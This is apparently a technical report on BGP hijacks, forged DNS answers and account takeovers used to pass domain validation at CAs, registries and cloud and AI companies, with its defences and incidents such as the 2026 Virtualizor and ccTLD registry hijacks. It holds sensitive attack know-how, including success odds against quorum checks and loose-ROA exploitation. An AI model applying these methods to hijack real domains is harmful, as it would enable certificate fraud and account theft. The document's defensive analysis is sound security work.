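| Kind of company | Route hijack | Port guessing | Forged fragment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address registries | 3 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 5 of 5 |
| Domain registrars | 11 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 11 of 11 |
| Cloud companies | 14 of 14 | 4 of 13 | 11 of 14 |
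| CAs | 5 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 5 of 5 |
| All, counting each company once | 28 of 30 | 4 of 24 | 27 of 30 |

The researchers' summary, APNIC's *The Hijackers Guide to the Galaxy* (2022), appears to swap the columns for route hijacks and forged fragments. The paper lists two registries whose resolvers are in a /24 and are therefore safe from more-specific hijacks, and three cloud companies that rejected the forged fragments.

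All 30 companies were open to at least one method, but the researchers could not necessarily have taken over accounts at all 30. They filled in the route-hijack column based on the size of each company's prefix, as Birge-Lee and colleagues had done for websites. A false DNS answer also isn't always enough to take over an account. Amazon and Microsoft required only an email address to start a password reset, whereas Google asked for the last password and a second factor. The researchers could not test password recovery at several companies, including Google, IBM and Oracle.

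The forged-fragment attack was also unreliable, whereas a more-specific route hijack worked every time once it had spread. Against a typical name server, each forged-fragment attempt had roughly a 0.1% chance of success, so the attacker would need around 700 attempts for a 50% chance. A failed attempt would normally send the reset email to the real customer, who would almost certainly notice well before then. Some name servers number their packets predictably, which raised the average chance of success to about 20%.

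#### Customers at risk

Dai and colleagues found contact details for 94,997 accounts at registries and registrars, mostly from public directories. A more-specific hijack would have worked against the email domains of 56% of the registry accounts and 45% of the registrar accounts. They estimated that attackers combining all three methods could take over accounts controlling 68% of the assigned IPv4 address space. This figure is high partly because a few large networks hold many addresses.

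The researchers could not make the same estimate for cloud accounts because no public list of cloud customers exists. They argue that the results should also apply to cloud accounts, since companies use the same email domains for them. That seems reasonable for the false DNS answer, which depends on the domain's name servers, but not for the rest of the attack, which depends on how each cloud company handles password recovery.

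More than 20% of the customers' domains had all their name servers in a single prefix. Hijacking that prefix would capture every DNS query for the domain, including a provider's query for a TXT record.

#### What a stolen account is worth

The researchers found, using their own Azure account, that an intruder could control the customer's virtual machines, create new accounts with the owner's privileges and transfer the subscription elsewhere. If Northmere had passed identity and business checks to rent its five hundred chips, the intruder would get the chips without going through either check. The intruder could probably also pass Anthropic's test of whether an applicant controls a cloud account.

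An attacker who steals a customer's account at a CA can sometimes skip domain validation. DigiCert and GoDaddy let account holders reissue an existing certificate with a new key without repeating the domain check, while Sectigo, GlobalSign and IdenTrust repeated the check. An attacker with a stolen registrar account can change the domain's name servers and then pass any domain check, and the result looks legitimate to the provider.

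An attacker who steals a registry account could use it to hijack routes by publishing a ROA that authorises their own network to announce the victim's addresses. Filters would then accept the false route. The researchers tested what a registry account can do with the cooperation of a large internet provider. They also transferred a block of 1,024 addresses to another account they had set up, and this triggered no alert.

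### Which conditions have changed

Both studies show that the attacks were feasible against the defences of their time, roughly 2017 for the certificates and 2019 to early 2021 for the accounts. Within about a week of the 2018 paper's presentation, Hollebeek (2018) recommended it to other CAs in *BGP attacks on Validation*, sent from his DigiCert address. Let's Encrypt had already begun testing checks from several places, partly because of the experiments.

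CAs may no longer rely on a file or DNS check made from only one place. CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC067v3* (2024) introduced this rule to make equal-prefix attacks harder. According to SwissSign, a Swiss CA, the requirement for at least two remote locations dates from 15 September 2025. Email checks, which three of the five CAs in the experiment used, are being phased out.

Networks have also become better at rejecting false routes. In 2020, Sun and colleagues reported that fewer than 20% of prefixes had a valid ROA. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) reported in *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* that the share was 57.1% for IPv4 by March 2025. But they put the number of networks known to check announcements against ROAs at between several hundred and just over 3,000, out of about 77,600. The 72% estimate from 2017 is therefore out of date as a measure of risk, but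 a more-specific hijack can still succeed where networks don't filter.

Account recovery has changed at some companies. APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, has replaced its login system since the tests. Google Cloud's mandatory second factor makes a stolen reset link much less useful. OpenAI's security setting for Daybreak members blocks this attack by turning off recovery by email. Customers who can still reset a password with only an email remain exposed if the company's resolver still accepts false answers.

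The routing rule behind the more-specific hijack has not changed, and an attacker can still choose when a check takes place. The requirement to check from several places applies only to CAs, so an AI company may still look up a TXT record from a single location. Neither study tested an AI company's domain check. Someone could test one by repeating the 2018 experiment with their own domain and addresses, without putting real customers at risk.

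## How well the proposed defences perform in tests

An equal-prefix hijack misdirects traffic from only part of the internet, so a CA can often catch one by repeating its check from another location. Researchers have tested this method, called multi-perspective validation, with live hijacks and simulations. Other defences protect the route, the DNS answer or the domain owner's choice of CA.

### Multi-perspective validation step by step

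Suppose someone asks a CA for a certificate for northmere.example:

1. The CA runs the usual check from its own data centre. If this primary check fails, the CA refuses the certificate.
2. The CA has several remote points, usually rented servers in other parts of the world, repeat the check. Each looks up the domain in DNS for itself.
3. Each remote point reports whether it found the expected token.
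4. The CA counts the remote points that disagree with the primary check, and issues the certificate only if there are few enough of them.

The limit in the last step is the quorum rule. With n remote points, of which a may disagree, an attacker has to capture the primary check and n − a remote points.

If a CA uses five remote points and allows one to disagree, an attacker must fool the primary check and at least four of the remote points. Suppose the CA runs its primary check from Ohio and has remote points in Oregon, Frankfurt, São Paulo, Singapore and Johannesburg. An attacker whose false route reaches all of these places except Singapore gets the certificate. If the route also misses Johannesburg, the CA refuses to issue it.

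CAs tolerate some disagreement because legitimate checks can fail in one place, for instance when a new DNS record has not yet reached every name server.

### Let's Encrypt's first deployment

Let's Encrypt began using the method in February 2020. It ran the primary check from Denver or Salt Lake City and the remote checks from three Amazon data centres, in Oregon, Ohio and Frankfurt. A domain could still pass validation if one of the three remote checks disagreed. *Experiences Deploying Multi-Vantage-Point Domain Validation at Let's Encrypt* (Birge-Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports tests of how many attacks this setup stopped.

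Researchers hijacked their own addresses on PEERING, the testbed used for the 2018 experiment, with 62 combinations of victim and attacker. In one test, the victim was at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the attacker at Northeastern University. The false route captured traffic from Let's Encrypt's own data centres and from Frankfurt, so a check from the data centres alone would have given the attacker a certificate. Checks from Oregon and Ohio still reached the victim, so Let's Encrypt refused to issue one.

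The researchers also simulated equal-prefix hijacks by 1,000 randomly chosen networks against domains that Let's Encrypt served. They defined a domain's resilience as the share of those attackers that would fail.

| | One data centre | Let's Encrypt's rule | All three remote points must agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live hijacks stopped | 48% | 67% | 94% |
| Resilience of the median domain in simulation | 62% | 94% | 98% |

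The simulation also showed a large gain for badly connected domains. At the tenth percentile, resilience rose from 10% to 59%.

Let's Encrypt's rule did much worse in the live test than in simulation, probably because some of the live attackers were better connected. The simulation used randomly chosen networks, most of which are small, whereas some of the testbed's sites have excellent connections. Two of the four hijacks that succeeded against every remote point came from the testbed's Amsterdam site. A determined attacker would also look for a good location, so the live figure may be the better estimate of how the rule would perform against one, although it comes from only a few sites.

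The extra checks added very little delay because Let's Encrypt ran them in parallel, and the Amazon servers usually finished a little faster than its own servers.

False failures were a bigger problem. The researchers examined 451 million checks from 20 days in September 2020. In 1.2% of them, the primary check passed but a remote one failed. Each day, Let's Encrypt temporarily refused about 1% of certificates for this reason. Most owners succeeded when they tried again, but 0.65% of the 36.8 million certificates, or about 240,000, had still not been issued by the end of the 20 days. About half of the disagreements between checks came from DNS problems, mostly name servers that were out of sync. In other cases, a firewall blocked the unfamiliar remote addresses, or a website's defences treated the burst of requests as an attack.

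### Adding name servers and RPKI to the model

That simulation covered only hijacks of web servers. Cimaszewski and colleagues also covered hijacks of name servers, using about 1.35 million domains that appeared in Let's Encrypt certificates in 2022. The median domain had its web servers in one prefix but depended on name servers in three, which gives an attacker more prefixes to target.

They also modelled RPKI, a system of signed records called ROAs that state which network may announce a prefix. For Let's Encrypt's three remote points, with one allowed to disagree, the results were:

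| What the model includes | Resilience of the median domain |
|---|---|
| Attacks on web servers only | 94.6% |
| Attacks on name servers too | 75.6% |
| The same, with RPKI as widely used as in 2022 | 88.6% |
| The same, with ROAs for every prefix | 99.6% |

With a single checking location, adding name servers cut the median from about 83% to 42%, before counting RPKI. The 76% for a single location in the paper's abstract appears to be the 75.6% from the second row of the table.

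The 88.6% figure means that a randomly chosen attacker would succeed against the median domain about one time in nine. Requiring all three remote points to agree raised the figure to 96.5%. Let's Encrypt could have done this without buying anything, but legitimate requests would have failed more often.

Adding a fourth remote point in Stockholm, with one disagreement still allowed, gave 93.2%. Frankfurt had been the only remote point outside the United States, so an attacker could ignore it and capture the two American ones. With Stockholm added, the attacker needed to capture three of the four, including at least one in Europe. Adding two extra points at Google and Microsoft and requiring full agreement gave 99.3%.

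### Live hijacks against deployed systems in 2025

Birge-Lee, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Evaluate MPIC Security using Real-World BGP Announcements*, replaced simulated routes with nearly 1,500 real hijacks of their own addresses. They used 32 sites belonging to Vultr, a hosting company that lets customers make BGP announcements. In each test:

1. One site played the victim and another the attacker, and both announced the same prefix at the same time.
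2. The researchers waited five minutes for the routes to spread.
3. They requested a domain check and recorded which site each checking point reached.

They did this for 106 locations at three cloud companies, Cloudflare's multi-perspective service and Let's Encrypt's test system. For each victim, they calculated the share of attackers that failed:

| System | Remote points | Allowed to disagree | Median resilience | Average resilience |
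|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single location | None | None | 53% | 50% |
| Let's Encrypt | 4 | 1 | 82% | 76% |
| Cloudflare | 8, with no primary | 0 | 97% | 84% |
| Best set at Google Cloud | 5 | 1 | 92% | 68% |
| Best set at Azure | 5 | 1 | 100% | 83% |
| Best set at AWS | 5 | 1 | 100% | 87% |

A median of 100% means no attacker succeeded against at least half of the victim sites. The averages are lower because some of the other sites were poorly protected.

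Adding locations helps less than simple arithmetic suggests. Suppose each of Let's Encrypt's checks had an independent, even chance of reaching the attacker. The attacker would need the primary check and either exactly three or all four of the remote ones:

chance of success = 1/2 × (4/16 + 1/16) = 5/32, or about 16%

If checks from different places failed independently, resilience would be 84%, but the measured average was 76%, so they tend to fail together. The problem was worst at Google Cloud, which by default keeps traffic on its own network for as long as possible. The researchers think this gives its data centres less varied routes to the outside world.

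Using more remote points can be slightly worse if the CA also tolerates more disagreement. The attacker needs four points whether the CA uses five and allows one to disagree or uses six and allows two. But there are 15 ways to choose four points from six, and only five ways to choose four from five. Moving from five points to six under these rules lowered the best median from 100% to 97% at AWS and from 92% to 90% at Google.

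If two points are allowed to disagree with the rest, the best arrangement often puts three points in each of two regions and the primary check in a third region. An attacker must then fool at least one point in each of the two regions. Spreading the points as widely as possible, with one or two in each region, would be weaker.

The figures for the best sets probably overstate their performance a little, because the researchers picked these sets from millions of combinations using the same hijacks on which they then scored them. The results for Let's Encrypt and Cloudflare do not have this problem.

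### What simulations and live tests leave out

Simulations rely on incomplete maps of which networks connect to each other and which pay others to carry their traffic. Real routers also don't always follow the standard routing preferences. The 2025 paper cites a comparison in which simulated paths differed from the real ones 80% of the time. The error in the resilience figures need not be as large, because a wrong path can still end at the right server, but small differences between simulated deployments are weak evidence that one is more resilient than another.

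Cimaszewski and colleagues also assume that the CA's software has no bugs, and they exclude ways of forging DNS answers without a hijack, such as port guessing. But they cautiously count a domain as beaten if an attacker can hijack the route to any one of its unprotected name servers, because an attack they cite forced all of Let's Encrypt's checking points to use the same name server.

The 2025 experiment avoids the problem of the map, but every victim and attacker was at the same hosting company, and the researchers did not attack name servers. Its 82% for Let's Encrypt is hard to compare with the 88.6% from 2023 because the two studies modelled different attackers and targets, and because Let's Encrypt had added a remote point between them.

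### The rule for CAs in December 2026

All 22 CAs and four browser makers that voted in 2024 supported making multi-perspective validation compulsory, according to the CA/Browser Forum. The requirements have tightened in stages, which the CA/Browser Forum (2026) sets out:

| From | Minimum remote points | Remote points an attacker must capture, besides the primary check |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2025 | 2 | None, because the CA could ignore disagreement |
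| 15 September 2025 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 March 2026 | 3 | 2 |
| 15 June 2026 | 4 | 3 |
| 15 December 2026 | 5 | 4 |

Certificate authorities (CAs) need at least four remote vantage points until 14 December 2026 and at least five from 15 December. One of these may fail to confirm the CA's own result, or two may if the CA uses six or more.

The points must be at least 500 kilometres from one another and from the primary location. They cannot share a DNS cache, because one forged answer could then mislead them all. The points that agree with the primary check must also span the regions of at least two of the five internet address registries. If a CA has four points in Europe and one in Asia, an attacker who captures only the European ones fails, even though four is normally enough.

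The rule still has weaknesses that attackers could exploit. A CA may retry a failed check immediately and without limit, although it must collect a fresh set of agreeing answers each time. The CA's compulsory audit does not cover the computers at the remote points. Those computers must use networks that take some measures against false routes, but the rule only recommends filtering with RPKI.

These duties bind companies only when they act as CAs. Amazon, for example, is also a CA, so it must follow them when it issues a certificate but not when it decides whether a customer may add a domain to a cloud account.

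### RPKI and the routes it lets through

A more-specific hijack defeats multi-perspective validation because the false route reaches nearly every checking point. RPKI can stop it earlier, when the attacker's neighbouring networks accept or reject the announcement.

Suppose Northmere's hosting company is network 64500 and announces 203.0.112.0/23. It signs a ROA saying that only network 64500 may originate this prefix. The ROA can also set a maximum length, which allows the network to announce smaller blocks within it. Networks that filter routes compare each announcement they receive with the ROA. The table shows what they do when an attacker in network 64510 tries four announcements:

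| Attacker's announcement | ROA allows only the /23 | ROA also allows /24s |
|---|---|---|
| The /23, with 64510 as the origin | Reject | Reject |
| The /24, with 64510 as the origin | Reject | Reject |
| The /23, with a forged link to 64500 | Accept | Accept |
| The /24, with a forged link to 64500 | Reject | Accept |

The last row shows why a loosely written ROA is dangerous. The hosting company may have allowed /24s for convenience, but unless it announces the /24 itself, the attacker's forged route is the most specific one and captures nearly all the traffic.

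A tight ROA still lets an attacker announce the /23 with a forged link to the real origin, because filtering checks only the origin of the path. But the forged link lengthens the attacker's path, which makes multi-perspective validation more likely to catch the attack. In the 2025 tests, every system reached a median resilience of 100% when the researchers modelled ROAs for every prefix.

Partial adoption weakens both defences, because an attacker can look for an unprotected target. Cimaszewski and colleagues found that 76.3% of domains had a ROA for at least one of the prefixes they depended on, but only 26.2% had one for every prefix.

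Northmere cannot sign a ROA for addresses that belong to its hosting company, but it can choose its suppliers. In 2022, ROAs covered 98.2% of the prefixes that Cloudflare used for name servers and 11.1% of those that UltraDNS used.

RPKI also depends on networks knowing their own customers. APNIC's *RPKI vs social engineering* describes a short hijack in 2025 that exploited weaknesses in how a provider took on new customers.

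### Cloudflare's test of a simple path check

When a network passes on a BGP announcement, it adds its own number to the front of the list of networks, so the first number in the list should belong to the neighbour that sent the announcement. A dishonest neighbour can leave out its own number. If network 64510 sends a list containing only 64500, the hosting company's number, it appears to be the hosting company, and the announcement appears to satisfy the ROA.

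An attacker that leaves itself out of the path also removes the extra step that makes a forged link less attractive. The 2023 and 2025 studies both assumed that an attacker who evaded RPKI would have a longer path, so their results for full RPKI adoption are too optimistic where the attacker's neighbours accept the shortened path.

In *Enforcing the First AS in BGP AS_PATHs* (2026), Herdes, Walters and Zhang of Cloudflare tested whether large carriers check that the first network number in a route's path belongs to the neighbour that sent it. They announced two of Cloudflare's prefixes to 14 internet backbone carriers, but put 402542 at the front of the path instead of Cloudflare's own number, 13335. A carrier that made the check would drop the route.

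Seven of the fourteen carriers tested, including AT&T, Cogent and Arelion, rejected the malformed list. The other seven, including Verizon, NTT and Lumen, accepted it. Most of those that accepted it used Juniper routers, which, unlike Cisco's, do not check for this error by default. Cloudflare could not safely test all its neighbouring networks, because some older set-ups would have dropped the whole connection on receiving the list.

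The test found that half of these carriers lack a check that is easy to implement, but it doesn't establish that those carriers would accept a hijack. Cloudflare was announcing addresses it was entitled to use, and a carrier might filter a small customer's announcements in other ways.

A newer system, Autonomous System Provider Authorization (ASPA), would check more of the path. It uses cryptography to validate the path between networks (Zhang and Herdes, 2026, *ASPA*). A network signs a list of its providers, so others can reject a path that runs through an implausible provider. But if the attacker has removed every network except the origin from the path, there is nothing left for ASPA to reject. Comparing the first number would still detect this.

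### DNSSEC

DNSSEC lets domain owners sign their DNS records. The zone above Northmere's, .example, publishes a signed fingerprint of Northmere's key, and a checker can follow these signatures up to the root of DNS. An attacker who hijacks Northmere's name servers can return a false TXT record but cannot sign it. The attacker also cannot pretend that Northmere does not use DNSSEC, because the fingerprint in .example shows that it does.

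DNSSEC prevents forged DNS answers however the attacker delivers them, including through a more-specific hijack or port guessing, so it is particularly useful for the TXT checks that AI companies run. For a file check, it protects only the lookup of the web server's address, and an attacker can still hijack the route to that server. Someone who steals Northmere's registrar account can also replace the DNSSEC keys.

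Since 15 March 2026, CAs have had to verify these signatures during the primary check. The remote points do not have to verify them, but if the primary check detects a forged answer, the CA cannot issue the certificate.

Few domains benefit. Cimaszewski and colleagues found complete signatures for only 5.6% of domains in 2022, and the CA/Browser Forum (2025) still described adoption as fairly low when it introduced the requirement.

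### CAA records with account binding

In a CAA record, Northmere can name not only the one CA it allows but also its own account and the method the CA must use:

`northmere.example.  CAA 0 issue "ca.example; accounturi=https://ca.example/acct/1234; validationmethods=dns-01"`

A CA that obeys this record will refuse an order from any other account, even if an attacker passes the domain check, and will not rely on a file check. An attacker who has only hijacked the route to Northmere's web server therefore cannot get a certificate from that CA.

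The attacker could also hijack the name servers and hide the CAA record, so CAs have to look for it from several places. After issuing a certificate, however, they may skip the remote lookups for the same applicant and domain for up to 398 days. Signing the record with DNSSEC prevents this attack more reliably. An owner who publishes the record and signs it is well protected against hijacks, but still exposed to theft of the CA account's key.

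A proposal would require certificate authorities (CAs) to obey the account and method settings from 15 March 2027, according to *Discussion Begins*, the notice that opened debate on it. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC098v2* (2026), 22 CAs voted for the proposal and one voted against it. All three browser makers that voted supported it. Since February 2026, Google's Chrome team has required CAs that use ACME to support the settings, according to Red Sift (2026).

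CAA applies to certificates, so it would not stop an impostor from claiming northmere.example at OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Certificate Transparency and shorter reuse

Certificate Transparency only detects attacks. Even if Northmere spots a false certificate in the logs, the attacker can use it until the CA revokes it. The fastest attack in the 2018 experiment took less than a minute, so even a prompt warning could come too late. The logs are still useful because they record false certificates however the attacker obtained them, including through a stolen registrar account.

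Monitoring BGP itself is less dependable. *Is Crunching Public Data the Right Approach to Detect BGP Hijacks?* (2025) shows that attackers can hide hijacks from two recent detection systems with little extra effort. The systems rely on public route data that nobody authenticates, so an attacker can feed them misleading announcements.

Shorter validation reuse reduces how long an attacker benefits from a false check, though it does not prevent one either. A certificate issued on the last day of the reuse period is valid for up to 200 days, so a hijacker who passed one check now could hold a working certificate for up to 400 days if nobody revoked it. From 15 March 2029, when certificates will last at most 47 days, the total will fall to 57 days.

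Checking more often doesn't give hijackers more opportunities, because they can already request a check whenever they like. But 57 days is still more than enough for a hijacker who needs the certificate only for an afternoon.

### Which defence stops which attack

| Defence | More-specific hijack | Equal-prefix hijack | Stolen registrar account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-perspective validation | Does not stop it | Usually prevents it | Does not stop it |
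| RPKI with a tight ROA | Prevents it where networks filter | Blocks a false origin but not a forged link | Does not stop it |
| Checking the first number in the path | Blocks it only if the attacker leaves itself out | The same | Does not stop it |
| DNSSEC | Prevents forged DNS answers | The same | Does not stop it |
| CAA with account binding | Prevents a false certificate if the CA sees the real record | The same | Does not stop it |
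| Certificate Transparency | Detects a false certificate | The same | Detects a false certificate |
| Shorter reuse | Limits how long a false check is useful | The same | Limits the harm after the owner regains control |

A cloud or AI company could adopt multi-perspective validation for its own domain checks fairly cheaply. Sectigo's *Open MPIC* (Sharkov, 2025) describes open-source software that does this, to which Sectigo and Princeton contributed. According to Sharkov, the software supports checks outside ACME, so a company could probably adapt it to look for its own TXT tokens.

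Servers would cost little. In the 2025 experiment, 27 checking points at AWS cost one cent because most of their use fell within a free allowance, and 39 rented machines at Azure cost $367. Engineers' time and false failures would cost more. If about 1% of honest customers failed at first, as at Let's Encrypt, some would contact support, but most could try again because OpenAI gives customers seven days to complete each verification.

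To verify DNSSEC signatures, the company mainly has to configure its resolver. This would protect only the few customers who sign their domains, and those with broken signatures would have to fix them before they could pass the check. The company can also run its checks from networks that filter routes with RPKI and cover its own addresses with tight ROAs, which makes the replies harder for an attacker to intercept.

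Expiring old verifications would make more work for customers. Many will have deleted their TXT records, and a provider that suddenly withdrew their verification might lock their employees out of their accounts. The provider would have to warn administrators first and give them time to publish a new token. For new claims, a second check a day later should defeat an attacker who can hold a false route for only a few minutes, though customers would have to wait that day. None of these studies tested a second check.

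Instead of using a public log, a company could notify its existing users at northmere.example whenever someone claims the domain. This costs almost nothing but, like Certificate Transparency, can expose a false claim only after it has been made. The company should send the notice again a day or two later, since an attacker who has hijacked the domain's mail could intercept the first one.

A company that does not want to run its own checks could ask for a certificate, as Amazon's CloudFront does, and so benefit from the CA's multi-perspective validation. It should require a newly issued certificate, although the CA may still have relied on an old domain check to issue it.

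## Real attacks on domain validation, 2018 to 2026

Criminals have used false routes and false DNS records to empty cryptocurrency wallets, spread malware and obtain certificates for Google's domains. Some of these attacks deceived a CA. Others used a fake website without a valid certificate and relied on visitors to ignore the browser's warning, so they are much weaker evidence about domain checks.

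### Cryptocurrency thefts in 2018 and 2022

In 2018 attackers hijacked the route to Amazon's DNS service, according to Kentik, a network monitoring company. When people looked up myetherwallet.com, a website for managing cryptocurrency, the attackers answered with the address of a fake copy. Some visitors logged in there and lost the contents of their wallets. According to reports at the time, no trusted CA had signed the fake site's certificate, so the victims would have had to click past a warning. The attackers could probably have avoided the warning by using the same false answers to pass a CA's domain check.

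In 2022, attackers used a valid certificate to rob users of KLAYswap, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange. KLAYswap's website loaded a script from Kakao, a South Korean internet company. In *Latest BGP Hijack Targets Hosting Software Vendor*, Madory (2026) quotes Princeton researchers, who found that the attackers first used a BGP hijack to deceive a CA into issuing the certificate. The attackers then sent KLAYswap's users a malicious script over an encrypted connection. Because the certificate was valid, it would not trigger a browser warning, and the attack worked even though both companies had set up encryption properly.

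Users of Celer Bridge, a service for moving cryptocurrency between blockchains, lost money in another hijack that year, and the attackers reportedly obtained a certificate again. Amazon hosted the service, and Amazon's ROAs at the time allowed several networks to announce the addresses in blocks of any size from a /10 to a /24, so RPKI filtering offered little protection. Amazon has since limited its ROAs to the exact prefixes it announces.

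Money disappeared in all three cases, so somebody was bound to notice.

### The false Virtualizor update

Hosting companies use the program Virtualizor to manage the virtual servers they rent out. Its developer, Softaculous, kept its update server and billing website at Hetzner, a large German hosting company. Over about 33 hours from 28 August 2026, an attacker repeatedly diverted traffic meant for both, according to Softaculous' *Security Incident* (2026).

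#### What the attacker hijacked

Hetzner normally announced 162.55.0.0/16, a block of 65,536 addresses. At 20:57 UTC on 28 August, somebody began announcing 162.55.80.0/24, the part that contained Softaculous's servers. The false route came through NexonHost, a smaller hosting company, and the carrier Zet.net. Madory thinks either someone had broken into NexonHost's network or one of its customers had exploited gaps in its security.

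Softaculous reconstructed the hijack from the routing tables of 368 networks that share them with RIPE, the European address registry. These snapshots show how the attacker gained and lost the traffic:

| Time (UTC) | Networks using the attacker's route | Networks using Hetzner's own /24 |
|---|---|---|
| 29 August, 00:00 | 269 | 0 |
| 29 August, 08:00 | 262 | 0 |
| 29 August, 08:50 | 13 | 341 |
| 29 August, 09:00 | 0 | 359 |
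| 29 August, 15:00 | 0 | 0 |
| 29 August, 20:00 | 270 | 0 |
| 30 August, 05:40 | 262 | 0 |
| 30 August, 06:10 | 0 | 349 |

Hetzner countered by announcing the /24 itself at 08:44 on 29 August, almost 12 hours after the hijack began. It withdrew this route in the early afternoon, and the attacker returned about six hours later. Hetzner announced the /24 again the next morning and left it in place.

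The false route was also very unstable. For almost five hours on the first night, only one or two of the 368 networks appeared to have it, although Softaculous warns that some snapshots undercount. Many routers temporarily ignore a route that keeps appearing and disappearing. The instability made the hijack less useful for intercepting a particular customer's update, but it hardly hindered getting a certificate, because an attacker can order one while the route is working.

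#### Why the domain check passed

Let's Encrypt issued the certificate even though it checks domains from several places. Hetzner was not announcing a /24 when the hijack began, so the attacker's /24 was the most specific route on every network it reached. Madory concludes that the route spread widely enough for the attacker to control a quorum of the checks.

Under the minimum then in force, an attacker had to fool the primary check and three of four remote ones. When the false route was up, typically about 72% of the networks in Softaculous's sample had it. Suppose each of Let's Encrypt's five checks had the same chance of reaching the attacker, independently of the others:

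chance of success = 0.72 × (0.72<sup>4</sup> + 4 × 0.72<sup>3</sup> × 0.28) ≈ 0.49

An attacker who failed could simply order another certificate, so even these odds would have been good enough.

The attacker's real odds were probably better. A network that had rejected the false /24 would still send Softaculous's traffic towards Hetzner's /16, and a carrier further along could have accepted the /24 and passed the traffic to the attacker. This may be why Antonis (2026), a network operator who discussed the case on a RIPE mailing list, wrote that the attacker drew 100% of the traffic. Softaculous's account does not include the results of Let's Encrypt's individual checks, which would show how many the attacker fooled.

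Hetzner had a ROA for these addresses, but RPKI did not limit the spread because the ROA allowed any block from a /16 down to a /24. The false /24 therefore counted as valid once the attacker put Hetzner's network number at the end of the path. The false route never reached more than 272 of the 368 at once, while Hetzner's own /24 reached 363, so some networks still rejected the false one for other reasons.

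Antonis was almost certain that Let's Encrypt would have refused the certificate if the ROA had allowed only the /16. Madory agrees that a strict ROA would have let the checks from several places catch the attack. The snapshots partly support this. Once Hetzner announced the same /24, the attacker was competing on equal terms but with a longer path, and soon lost every network in the sample. In networks that filter routes, a strict ROA would have forced the attacker into a similar contest over the /16. Networks that don't filter would still have preferred the false /24, so the outcome would have depended on which networks carried Let's Encrypt's checks. A refusal looks likely, though "almost certain" seems a little strong.

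NexonHost and Zet.net could also have stopped the route. Hetzner was not NexonHost's customer, so a carrier that kept a list of the networks behind each of its customers would have had good reason to reject the route.

#### What the attacker gained

The certificate covered 26 names, including the update server and the billing website. Some Virtualizor installations requested an update while the false route was active, and the attacker's server sent them a malicious package. Softaculous's software did not yet verify update signatures, so it installed the package, which added a service disguised as a Java update.

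Softaculous believes this affected only a handful of servers. It cannot list them because the requests went to the attacker's machine and do not appear in Softaculous's logs, so it told every Virtualizor operator to look for the false service. It also told customers who had logged in to the billing site during the hijack to change their passwords. Someone who controls a Virtualizor installation could probably use the virtual servers it manages without applying to the hosting company as a customer.

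#### Who noticed, and what was missing

Softaculous reported the hijack to Hetzner and had to escalate repeatedly before Hetzner acted. Softaculous says Hetzner never alerted it and acknowledged the incident only after another message on 31 August. Private DevOps points out that this is one side's version, and that Hetzner had published nothing on its status page or in its pressroom. The technical explanation therefore comes mainly from outsiders using public routing data. That data is good evidence of which routes existed, but not of what Hetzner's staff knew at the time.

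Hetzner could have caught the hijack earlier by monitoring announcements of its own addresses. The forged origin made the new /24 look like Hetzner's, but Madory notes that nearly every observer saw it arriving through one little-known hosting company, which should have triggered an alert. Madory works for Kentik, which sells this kind of monitoring, but his point seems sound.

Softaculous's software did not require updates to be signed. If it had, the attacker could not have installed anything, even by diverting every request. A CAA record naming Softaculous's own account might also have stopped the attacker from getting the certificate, provided that the name servers were outside the hijacked block.

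### Three hijacked country registries

Each domain ending, such as .com or .gh, has a registry that publishes the name servers for every domain under it. In September 2026 attackers compromised the registries of Ghana (.gh), Sierra Leone (.sl) and American Samoa (.as). Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) reports that the attackers changed DNS records and obtained certificates for several of Google's domains and for other organisations' domains. They did not break into Google's systems.

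Akamai (2026) counts at least 12 certificates for Google and YouTube domains. Let's Encrypt issued 11 and ZeroSSL, another provider of free certificates, issued one. The .gh certificates date from 22 September, the .sl certificates from 25 September and the .as certificates from 27 September. Akamai attributes the figure of 12 to Google's disclosure, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google gave no number, so the figure more likely comes from the public logs.

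The technology news site iTnews found 32 certificates, including those for the other victims, according to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*. At each registry, the attackers obtained most of the certificates within about 90 minutes. The certificates included wildcard certificates and one from Cloudflare's CA for a domain linked to another large technology company.

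#### Why more checking points would not have helped

Suppose Northmere also owns northmere.gh, and the attackers want a certificate for it:

1. They break into the .gh registry and replace Northmere's name servers with their own.
2. They order the certificate, receive a token and publish it in a TXT record on their name servers.
3. The CA's primary check asks the registry where to find the name servers for northmere.gh, and the registry gives the attackers' machines.
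4. The CA's remote points in other parts of the world ask the same registry and get the same answer.
5. Every check finds the right token, so the CA issues the certificate.

Every request reached the genuine registry, but the record there was false, so a CA checking from fifty locations would have received the same wrong answer at each one.

The owner's other defences also depend on the registry. Attackers who control it can replace or remove the fingerprint that Northmere's DNSSEC signatures rely on. They can also leave Northmere's CAA record off their own name servers. Google had no reason to think the CAs had done anything wrong. That seems fair, because the checks correctly established who controlled the domains at that moment.

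This weakness is old. In November 2017 a contributor to a Mozilla mailing list noticed that many certificates for .tg, Togo's top-level domain, had been added to Firefox's list of blocked certificates. Cater (2017) wrote in *tg Certificates Issued by Let's Encrypt* that they dated from 1 November and included one for google.tg. A comment with the blocklist gave "registry problems" as the cause.

#### How Google responded

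Google learned of the 2026 hijacks in the week before it disclosed them on 6 October. The .gh certificates had existed for at least five days by then. CAs had revoked all 12 of the Google and YouTube certificates by 1 October, and Google separately blocked them in Chrome. It then used Certificate Transparency to find other victims, including large global brands, and blocked the certificates obtained by hijacking their domains too.

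Google did not disclose who carried out the attacks or how they entered the registries, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack three country-code domain registries, obtain HTTPS certificates for Google domains* (2026). The published accounts also do not establish whether the attackers used the certificates to intercept traffic. They could have done so while they controlled the DNS records, because browsers would have accepted a copy of a Google website as genuine.

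#### CAA records and cached checks

Attackers may still be able to get certificates for a domain after its owner regains control, because a CA may still have their successful check on file. If attackers passed a check for northmere.gh on 22 September 2026, the limits on validation reuse would let the CA keep issuing them certificates until 14 March 2027, almost six months after the hijack. Revoking the first certificate would not by itself erase the check.

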